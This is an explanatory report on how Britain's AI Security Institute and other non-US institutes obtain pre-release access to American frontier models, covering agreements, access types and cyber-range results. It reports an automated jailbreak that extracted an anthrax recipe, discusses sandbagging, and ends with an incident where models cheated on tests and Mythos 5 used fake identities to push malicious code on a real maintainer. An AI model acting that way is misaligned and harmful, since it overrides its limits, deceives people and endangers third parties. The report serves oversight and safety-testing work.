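# Access to unreleased American AI models for safety institutes outside the United States

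## Who tests unreleased AI models outside the United States, and what does access mean?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, build these models. Several governments run institutes that test them for dangers, such as helping someone plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon, sometimes before the developer releases them. An outside evaluator who can use a model before its release has pre-deployment access. Outside the United States, this access depends mostly on developers' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the best-known foreign evaluator, has no legal power to make a company share a model.

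The US government disrupted this arrangement twice in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews. Access was restored after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted.

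### Why governments test the models

A model's abilities come from training on very large amounts of data rather than from code that developers write line by line, so people find out what it can do largely by trying it. The companies test their own models, but they also have a product to sell. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," said Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created AISI, in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

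The same article describes a working session in May 2026 in which four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Such refusals are part of a model's safeguards, along with the filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop misuse. AISI had by then found major gaps in every leading model it had tested. It tells the developer what it found, and the developer tries to fix it. The practical argument for testing early is that the developer can fix problems before most attackers have access to the model.

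### The evaluators

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it that November, as the AI Safety Institute, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The technology secretary Peter Kyle changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. In a letter to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name fitted the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI is a research organisation inside a government department. It can publish findings and advise ministers but cannot order a developer to do anything.

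The AI Security Institute is large by the standards of the field. It lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, which the Biden administration set up as the US AI Safety Institute. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most writing on its work uses the older abbreviation. It has $10 million a year and, as of November, no permanent leader. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts that sum at about one-eighth of the British budget. The fraction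 may be closer to one-ninth, since AISI's £66 million comes to about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May. The United States has most of the developers but a much smaller public testing body, which helps to explain why American companies have worked with the British one.

The EU AI Office, a European Commission body created in 2024, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The law lets it request documents and evaluate models, but RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator.

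Other governments followed the British model, often with British help. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada founded institutes in 2024. Japan's is in a public information technology agency, Singapore's is in a university research centre, and South Korea's is in a state-funded research institute. Canada's started with C$50 million over five years, a small fraction of AISI's funding. India announced an institute in 2025, as a network of universities and other research partners around a government hub, and Australia opened one in 2026. China and France have similar bodies. But The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing when the company first shared it in April 2026.

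### What an evaluator can receive

A developer can grant an institute some parts of access and withhold others, though news reports tend to treat access as all or nothing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. The paper is based on public documents, so private arrangements may go further than it describes.

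An evaluator without early access can still test the released product. But that product's safeguards hide what the underlying model can do, query limits can make the results statistically weak, and the public is already exposed to any danger the evaluator finds.

**Queries.** In the simplest form of early access, the evaluator sends prompts to the model and reads its answers. Specialists call this black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most third-party evaluations. It is enough to find many jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards), and the anthrax session worked this way. But nobody can try every prompt, so when testers find nothing, the model may be harmless or the testers may not have thought of the right prompt.

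A developer can give evaluators a model with reduced safeguards by switching off its classifiers (separate programs that screen prompts and answers) or by supplying a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. Evaluators can then test what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards, with less risk of mistaking a refusal for inability.

In a recent test, AISI asked OpenAI models to take administrative control of the research systems in Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models'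 safeguards were also disabled throughout, so the test measured their ability but left open whether an ordinary customer could get the same work out of the product. To find that out, an evaluator also needs a version with safeguards, close to the one the developer will release.

**The model's reasoning.** Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain-of-thought, before they answer, and developers do not always show customers the raw text. An evaluator who sees only a wrong answer cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability, declined the task or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). The raw reasoning can help distinguish these cases. It can also show that a model has recognised it is being tested, which is one of AISI's research subjects. This evidence is weaker than a measured result because the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

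**Probabilities.** A model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the developer reveals the logarithms of those probabilities, an evaluator can add them up along a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x*:

log p(*y* | *x*) = Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only send prompts needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities can calculate the probability of that answer in a single pass. This works only for answers the evaluator already has, and a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways. But it saves a lot of sampling when time is short.

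**Fine-tuning** access lets evaluators train the model further on examples they choose. Charnock and colleagues argue that this gives a more reliable upper bound on dangerous abilities, because a little extra training can bring out behaviour that prompting does not. They think it is especially valuable when customers will also be able to fine-tune the model. Customers can always do this with an open-weight model, because anyone may download and run its weights. Fine-tuning tests are also relevant to theft, since someone who stole a closed model could retrain it in the same way.

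**Weights and internals.** Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and together with the model's architecture they make up the working model. White-box access lets an evaluator examine the internal activity that the weights produce, look there for signs of deception, or alter that activity to see whether a hidden ability appears. Some flaws are very hard to find any other way, such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from open-weight models, though, and as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model.

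Evaluators can study a model's internals without having a copy of it. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer tools through an interface, or invite evaluators to its offices. The difference matters politically for a foreign institute because the company can withdraw tools that run on its servers, while a copy in London would keep running. Developers have strong commercial and security reasons never to hand over a copy.

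Access can include **internal documents** about the training data, the tools and instructions the released model will have, the company's own test results and the design of its safeguards. A list of dangerous topics in the training data helps an evaluator choose what to test. Full internal test records let the evaluator check the company's claims. OpenAI once gave METR, an American non-profit evaluator, only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones.

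In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that the companies gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with documented vulnerabilities. But The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Some private evaluators now get more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a November 2026 arrangement under which OpenAI offers METR and three other organisations source code, training data, unfinished models and conversations with the engineers responsible, depending on what each assessment requires.

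The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run their existing tests and find the obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design a test for the new model, or repair and repeat one that went wrong. Short windows become more limiting as models take on longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, so a five-day window allows only two such runs in sequence. A longer window delays the release, and the developer may keep changing the model during testing, so the version tested may differ from the one released.

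When an institute's access begins matters as much as how long it lasts. On 30 November 2026, AISI's directors addressed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) to Downing Street. According to a summary by Inc. Russia (2026), they warn that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. An institute that receives a model a week before the public can therefore still be months behind the developer's own staff.

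These parts are poor substitutes for one another. An evaluator with four days can make little use of a thick file of documents, and no document will reveal a backdoor that nobody at the company knows about. Developers also have real reasons to limit access. A helpful-only model could assist a malicious evaluator with an actual attack, log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and supervising outsiders takes up staff time just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues believe that companies can manage most of these problems with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and audit logs, and that they can already offer fine-tuning and log-probabilities. That seems right for an evaluator with AISI's security resources, but it is less obvious for a small institute that doesn't have them yet.

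### Testing, cyber defence and ordinary use

Companies let outsiders use restricted models for several reasons, and news coverage of Anthropic's Mythos models often confuses safety testing with the others. Anthropic kept the first Mythos from the public in April 2026 for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI received the model to measure that danger. Cybersecurity researchers and companies received it through a programme called Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their own systems. A bank that uses Mythos this way learns about its own software but does not produce an independent assessment of the model. Anthropic widened access to Mythos in early June, with European organisations in mind. This was good news for defenders, but it did not in itself give any European government a part in testing.

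Ordinary commercial use is another kind of access. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general customers, three days before the letter of 12 June. The letter demanded an end to access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". Anthropic could not easily cut off only foreign nationals, so it suspended the models for everyone, including customers who had no part in safety testing. The September request concerned a testing institute's access to unreleased models and did not affect existing customers. Governments can also be customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new British biosecurity laboratory, which will use them to detect biological threats.

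The phrase "trusted partner" is also confusing, because it means any organisation chosen to receive a restricted model before, or instead of, the public, which could be a power company as well as an evaluator. An American executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary preview in which the US government sees certain models before any trusted partner does.

### Where the developers are

A foreign institute that wants to evaluate a closed frontier model nearly always has to ask a company under the US government's authority. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American. Their main competition comes from China, where companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their models as open-weight, so a foreign institute can download them without asking permission. Europe has Mistral, in Paris, which is much smaller than the American leaders.

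Google DeepMind is hard to classify as British or American. It began as a London start-up, and Google bought it in 2014. Its headquarters are still in London, where many of the people behind Google's Gemini models work, and it has a research agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the institute recently expanded. Britain is therefore home to a major AI developer, but that developer belongs to Alphabet, Google's Californian parent company, and the American group makes the final decisions about releasing models.

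Google DeepMind's location in London gives its researchers limited protection against losing access to models. The June letter went only to Anthropic, but its wording covered the company's own foreign employees. An order to Google with the same wording would, on its face, bar Google DeepMind's British researchers from using models they had helped to build.

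## What do the access agreements oblige developers to do?

No published British agreement legally requires a developer to share a model before release. Most of the agreements are statements of intent, and only Google DeepMind's contains a promise of access to frontier models. Yet by mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all giving AISI new models to test before the public could use them. They had their own reasons, some of which become much weaker when the US government objects.

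### The pledges at Bletchley and Seoul

The promise of early access predates the institute. In June 2023, Sunak said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give British researchers early access to their new models, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. At the Bletchley summit on 2 November, he announced a wider agreement between "like-minded countries and AI companies" to test models before release. It was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding, according to UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023).

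The published text is much weaker than the announcement. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement that records what the participants in one session acknowledged. Ten companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They "recognised the importance of" working with governments on tests and "expressed the shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. No company committed to giving any institute access to a model. The participants agreed that testing should happen both before and after deployment, but they set no number of days and no consequence for a company that declined.

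The statement also gives governments a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". For most frontier models, this puts the United States first. Britain has a lesser role as a country where people will use the models. Governments plan to share test results with such countries when they can do so safely. The White House's request in September 2026 that American agencies go first therefore disrupted an established practice but was compatible with the Bletchley text.

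Many people nevertheless concluded that the companies had promised more. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* describes a voluntary commitment, secured before the summit, by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to give the British institute pre-release access. If the companies made that commitment, the published statement does not include its wording.

In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four developers that had agreed to pre-deployment testing had yet to provide access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The AI Safety Newsletter names the three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with Google DeepMind the exception. The Ada Lovelace Institute's list of four companies includes Microsoft but not Meta, so even well-informed observers disagreed about who had promised what. Anthropic had just released Claude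 3 without giving the UK AI Safety Institute time to test it first. "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement," said Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. The companies had not met an expectation that Sunak had raised in public, but it is hard to show that they broke a written commitment.

At the next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others had joined by February 2025. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* lists these commitments as voluntary, which means they don't oblige developers to give early access. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the trouble over early access, the department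 replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

Lawmakers who think a company has broken the Seoul commitments can do little but complain. MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* reports that British lawmakers accused the company of failing to honour them, particularly on transparency, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. A developer can be generous with government testers and still tell the public very little. Google DeepMind was reportedly the only company that had given the institute early access a year earlier.

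### The memoranda with individual companies

In 2025 Britain's technology department signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. All three are short and mostly concern public services, scientific research and economic growth. Each states that it is voluntary and not legally binding.

In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic and the government agree to continue their research, through AISI, on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum does not mention unreleased models. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is even looser. The two sides will work together to understand risks, and this "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI.

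Google DeepMind has made Britain the firmest promise of access. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), it will provide AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models". The agreement lasts 36 months, until about December 2028. It does not define "priority", which could mean receiving a model one day before paying customers or two months before. The other party to the agreement is Google LLC, an American company based in Mountain View, California.

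A separate research partnership accompanied that memorandum. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind would share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI and that the two would publish joint reports. The plan is for joint research and gives the institute no stated right to publish its test results if the company objects.

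Microsoft's agreement dates from May 2026. The company's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced that it would work with the British and American institutes to test its frontier models and assess their safeguards. Both this announcement and the AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describe the British part as research on evaluation methods, safeguards and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Neither mentions a British right to access models before release. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that the company would give its models to both institutes for pre-deployment testing. That may turn out to be true, but the announcements support it only for the American institute.

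| Agreement | Access to models | Timing | Publication and confidentiality | Duration and exit | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley statement, 2023 | Shared ambition to collaborate on tests | Before and after deployment; no minimum period | Governments plan to share results where safe | No term | No legal duty to share |
| Anthropic memorandum, 2025 | Continued research with AISI | No term | No term | No term | Not binding |
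| OpenAI memorandum, 2025 | Possible information-sharing programme | No term | No term | No term | Not binding |
| Google DeepMind memorandum, 2025 | "Priority technical access" | No term | Data-protection rules only | 36 months; no notice period | Not binding |
| Microsoft announcement, 2026 | Joint work to test models and safeguards | Not announced | Microsoft will share lessons | Not announced | Not announced |

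The lack of exit terms matters less than it would in a contract, because a company that has no duty to share can stop without notice.

### What the public does not know

Stricter, unpublished terms may exist, since all three memoranda allow for separate binding agreements. An institute that receives unreleased models and details of their safeguards has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. But such an agreement would mainly restrict AISI, and it need not oblige the company to send the next model.

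Outsiders therefore don't know how many days of testing a developer has agreed to, which versions of a model it must supply, or whether it can delay or block publication. The government also refuses to give a full list of the models. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" because of "commercial and security sensitivities". He gave the same reply about xAI's Grok in March. Both replies appear in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on a site that republishes parliamentary records.

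Ministers usually don't say which models AISI has received, but they do make exceptions. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had received both Mythos and Fable before their release. Ministers have good reasons to keep quiet about a product that a company hasn't announced. Those reasons are weaker once the product is on sale, and continued silence makes it hard for Parliament to notice that a developer has stopped sharing models. When ministers don't mention a model, its developer may have refused access, or the ministers may be following their usual rule.

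### Which models Britain has received

Narayan gave the most detailed official account to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Narayan said Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-deployment access to closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. When the MP Charlie Maynard asked whether that meant all their models, Narayan did not know about the first generation but said AISI had evaluated "all the core frontier models" among the recent ones.

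Meta, Microsoft and xAI were not on his list. He described the access more broadly at other times. In May he told the Commons that AISI had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before deployment, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). In August he told the Reuters reporter Sandle that access covered almost every frontier model from Western companies. His July statement is the safest to rely on, because he named the companies and was answering questions at the time. It is still a minister's account of his own department's success, and outsiders cannot check it without a list of models.

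Maynard also doubted the quality of the access. He told the committee that AISI could not verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration, and that it had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from a shortened testing period. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate these models and offered to send the committee more detail. Both men could be right, since an institute can run substantial tests and still run out of time before the final version is ready. None of the published agreements gives AISI a minimum testing period.

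The models that companies have shared are strong evidence that voluntary access still has value. In spring 2024 only Google DeepMind had reportedly given AISI a model before release. By summer 2026 three leading developers were doing so regularly, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which had reportedly held back two years earlier. Anthropic supplied Mythos while withholding it from the public as too dangerous. OpenAI supplied GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

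AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But that total includes tests after release, which need much less cooperation from the developer, and the government has never said how many models companies withheld in the same period.

The wording of the agreements explains little of the improvement. OpenAI supplied early models although its memorandum doesn't promise them. Anthropic's memorandum doesn't promise them either, so the company broke no published term when it later withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Narayan told the committee that Britain had a "very tenuous ability" to get models for evaluation, and that it owed this to the institute's skill. He argued that Britain should be careful about replacing an approach that worked, because to his knowledge no country outside the United States had obtained early access by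 law. That is a reasonable argument for building a good institute, but a good institute can still lose access when a developer's own government intervenes.

### The American agreements

The US institute also depends on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 it signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. They provide a framework for it to receive "major new models" before and after public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This is more definite than anything in the British memoranda, but Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes these agreements as not legally binding either.

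The institute, by then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, evaluators from across the government can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased.

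In 2024 the American institute planned to give the two companies feedback in close collaboration with its British partner. The 2026 announcement does not mention Britain, and it lists the state of international AI competition among the things the agreements will help the government understand. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes a separate understanding between Britain and the American institute, under which the two were to test models jointly and share access to them. This in principle gives AISI a second way to reach a model that a developer has not sent to London, but it would be little help in a dispute with Washington, because the US government could close that route too.

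The main difference between the two countries' agreements is how much power the department behind each one has over developers. CAISI works under the direction of the Commerce Secretary, who ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users on 12 June 2026. A developer may be free to refuse CAISI a model, but it would be refusing a department that can restrict its business abroad, which developers can recognise without a threat from CAISI. AISI belongs to a department with no comparable power over a Californian company.

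### Why companies share, and what changes when Washington objects

Good testing helps the company that made the model, and AISI does it at public expense. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, summarises what the companies reported in September 2025. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities while testing the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI changed its products, policies and classifiers in response. Anthropic redesigned its whole safeguard system after government testers found one severe jailbreak, according to CyberScoop.

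Governments also have knowledge that a software company would struggle to get by hiring. Microsoft says that testing for national security risks depends on expertise held by the institutes and the agencies they work with. OpenAI and Anthropic spent time and money changing their products, which is better evidence that they valued the institutes' work than praise would be, because companies that want good relations with governments have reason to flatter them.

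British testing would be just as useful if the American government objected to it, but the developer would have to consider whether CAISI could do enough of the work instead. Although CAISI has classified facilities and a growing set of agreements, its budget is a small fraction of AISI's, so it probably can't replace everything the British testers do. A developer would therefore still have a technical reason to want AISI back, though it may not think that reason justifies a quarrel with its own government.

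The reputational benefit of British testing is easier to replace. A company gains some trust by telling customers that a government has tested its model, and loses some if it appears to be hiding the model from testers. Once Washington objects, the company can cite CAISI's tests instead and blame the US government for the lack of British ones.

Companies also share to stay on good terms with governments that may be customers or help them build data centres. OpenAI's memorandum covers the use of its models in public services and possible participation in AI Growth Zones, the areas Britain has chosen for AI infrastructure. Although the Google DeepMind text rules out any advantage in competitive processes, goodwill still matters in a relationship this broad. An American objection weakens this motive most, because the company has to choose which government to disappoint, and Washington can do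 more to help or harm it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his preference clear when he welcomed the 2024 agreement with the US institute. "We think it's important that this happens at the national level," he wrote in a statement reproduced by SC Media, adding that the United States needed to continue to lead.

Companies may also hope to avoid regulation. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, connects their closer relations with testing institutes to wider attempts to hold off strict rules in Britain and the United States. The timing of the American agreements fits this explanation. Reuters reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) that California's legislators were about to vote on a broad AI bill when the first two companies signed. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier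 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the 2026 signings came a day after reports that the White House was considering clearance of new models before release. This timing doesn't prove a motive, and the companies may have been negotiating for months.

Regulation has been a more distant prospect in Britain. Narayan told the committee in July that he did not rule out a law on access, and told Sandle in August that the government would look at regulation if it seemed likely to help. A firm threat of a testing law could give developers a reason to keep sharing even while Washington objected, since each refusal would strengthen the case for the law. But ministers have so far said only that they would consider one, which gives a company little reason to put a possible British law ahead of a request from the White House.

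## What has early testing by a foreign institute found?

AISI has measured how fast AI models are improving at hacking, caught models attacking people and systems outside the test, and found weaknesses in safeguards that developers then repaired. Britain would keep some of this without early access, because some of the results came from models already released, and several depended more on the developer switching off its filters than on when AISI got access. How much Britain would lose therefore depends, test by test, on whether AISI needed the model before its release, whether it needed a version that the public never gets, and whether the result changed a release or a safeguard.

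### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests hacking ability partly with short, self-contained puzzles that require a model to find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden data. Real attackers have to link dozens of steps across many computers, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours.

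AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's first Mythos model became the first to finish this range, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos also solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time, which no model could solve before April 2025.

Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress near that limit, so an attacker with more money might get further. But the range had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and AISI had given it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

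Anthropic then gave AISI a checkpoint (a saved version) of the same model from later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, an industrial control systems range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

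With only ten attempts each, two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence. If the newer checkpoint was stronger, a test of one early version does not show what a later version of the same model can do.

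Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's abilities. AISI's results mattered because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have settled this argument with its own tests. The results confirmed a real advance, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos. Mythos was therefore less exceptional than its restricted launch suggested.

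An institute could test Mythos only through early access, because the public could not use the model. OpenAI did release GPT-5.5, so AISI could have tested it after release, subject to the product's safeguards. Neither result is known to have changed a release. Anthropic announced that it was restricting Mythos before AISI published its findings, though the company may already have seen them.

### Measuring the trend

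AISI also combines its puzzle results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. If the horizon doubles every *T* months, then after *t* months it has grown from *h*₀ to:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ · 2^(*t*/*T*)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, the horizon grows by only about 3% in a week but becomes 2.4 times as long in six months. An institute that receives each model a week late can therefore still follow the trend, but one that never sees the models a company keeps for internal use could be badly wrong about it.

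The estimate is uncertain, though the trend does not depend on one result. AISI found that leaving out any single model moved the February figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the suite contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, even under a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI therefore needs harder tests to measure newer models.

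Zero Energy, the hardened network that both Astra models defeated, was meant to be such a test. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. AISI expected no public model to finish it in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. Help Net Security gives the model's median time as 15.4 hours, just over a third of GPT-6 Astra's, and its median cost as $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

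AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it in mid-November. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each would take more than four days in sequence, so AISI must have run several at once. This allowed AISI to repeat the test but left no time to rebuild it if it was faulty. The router error that gave the models a better start is still in the published results, and AISI plans to correct it in the next version of the range. AISI had also turned off a standard Windows password protection because it worked badly in the simulation.

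Early access probably mattered less here than the disabled safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on 1 December, about two weeks after the release. If OpenAI had supplied the same unprotected version on launch day, AISI could have published only a few days later. The public product would not have been enough. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that the released model had stricter protections than the version AISI tested. OpenAI did not say that it added these protections because of AISI's result.

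### Attacks outside the test

In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested cheated at least occasionally on its cyber evaluations, meaning the model took a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the rate of attempted cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. A week later AISI discovered that some models had gone much further than cheating on a simulation.

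AISI ran 122 attempts at two cyber ranges, using seven models. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

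Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, so the Mythos figure should not be read as a 21% chance of such behaviour.

AISI's own mistakes also contributed. It had not forbidden the agents to use the internet for attacks, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI adds that AISI named several systems as off limits in the instructions but never explained how the agents could use the open internet. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote, harshly but fairly, that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the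 first of these actions, and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

The faulty instructions do not fully explain this behavior, because Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly. The runs are good evidence that a model can start and sustain a deception of real people without anyone telling it to, though they give little indication of how often this would happen elsewhere.

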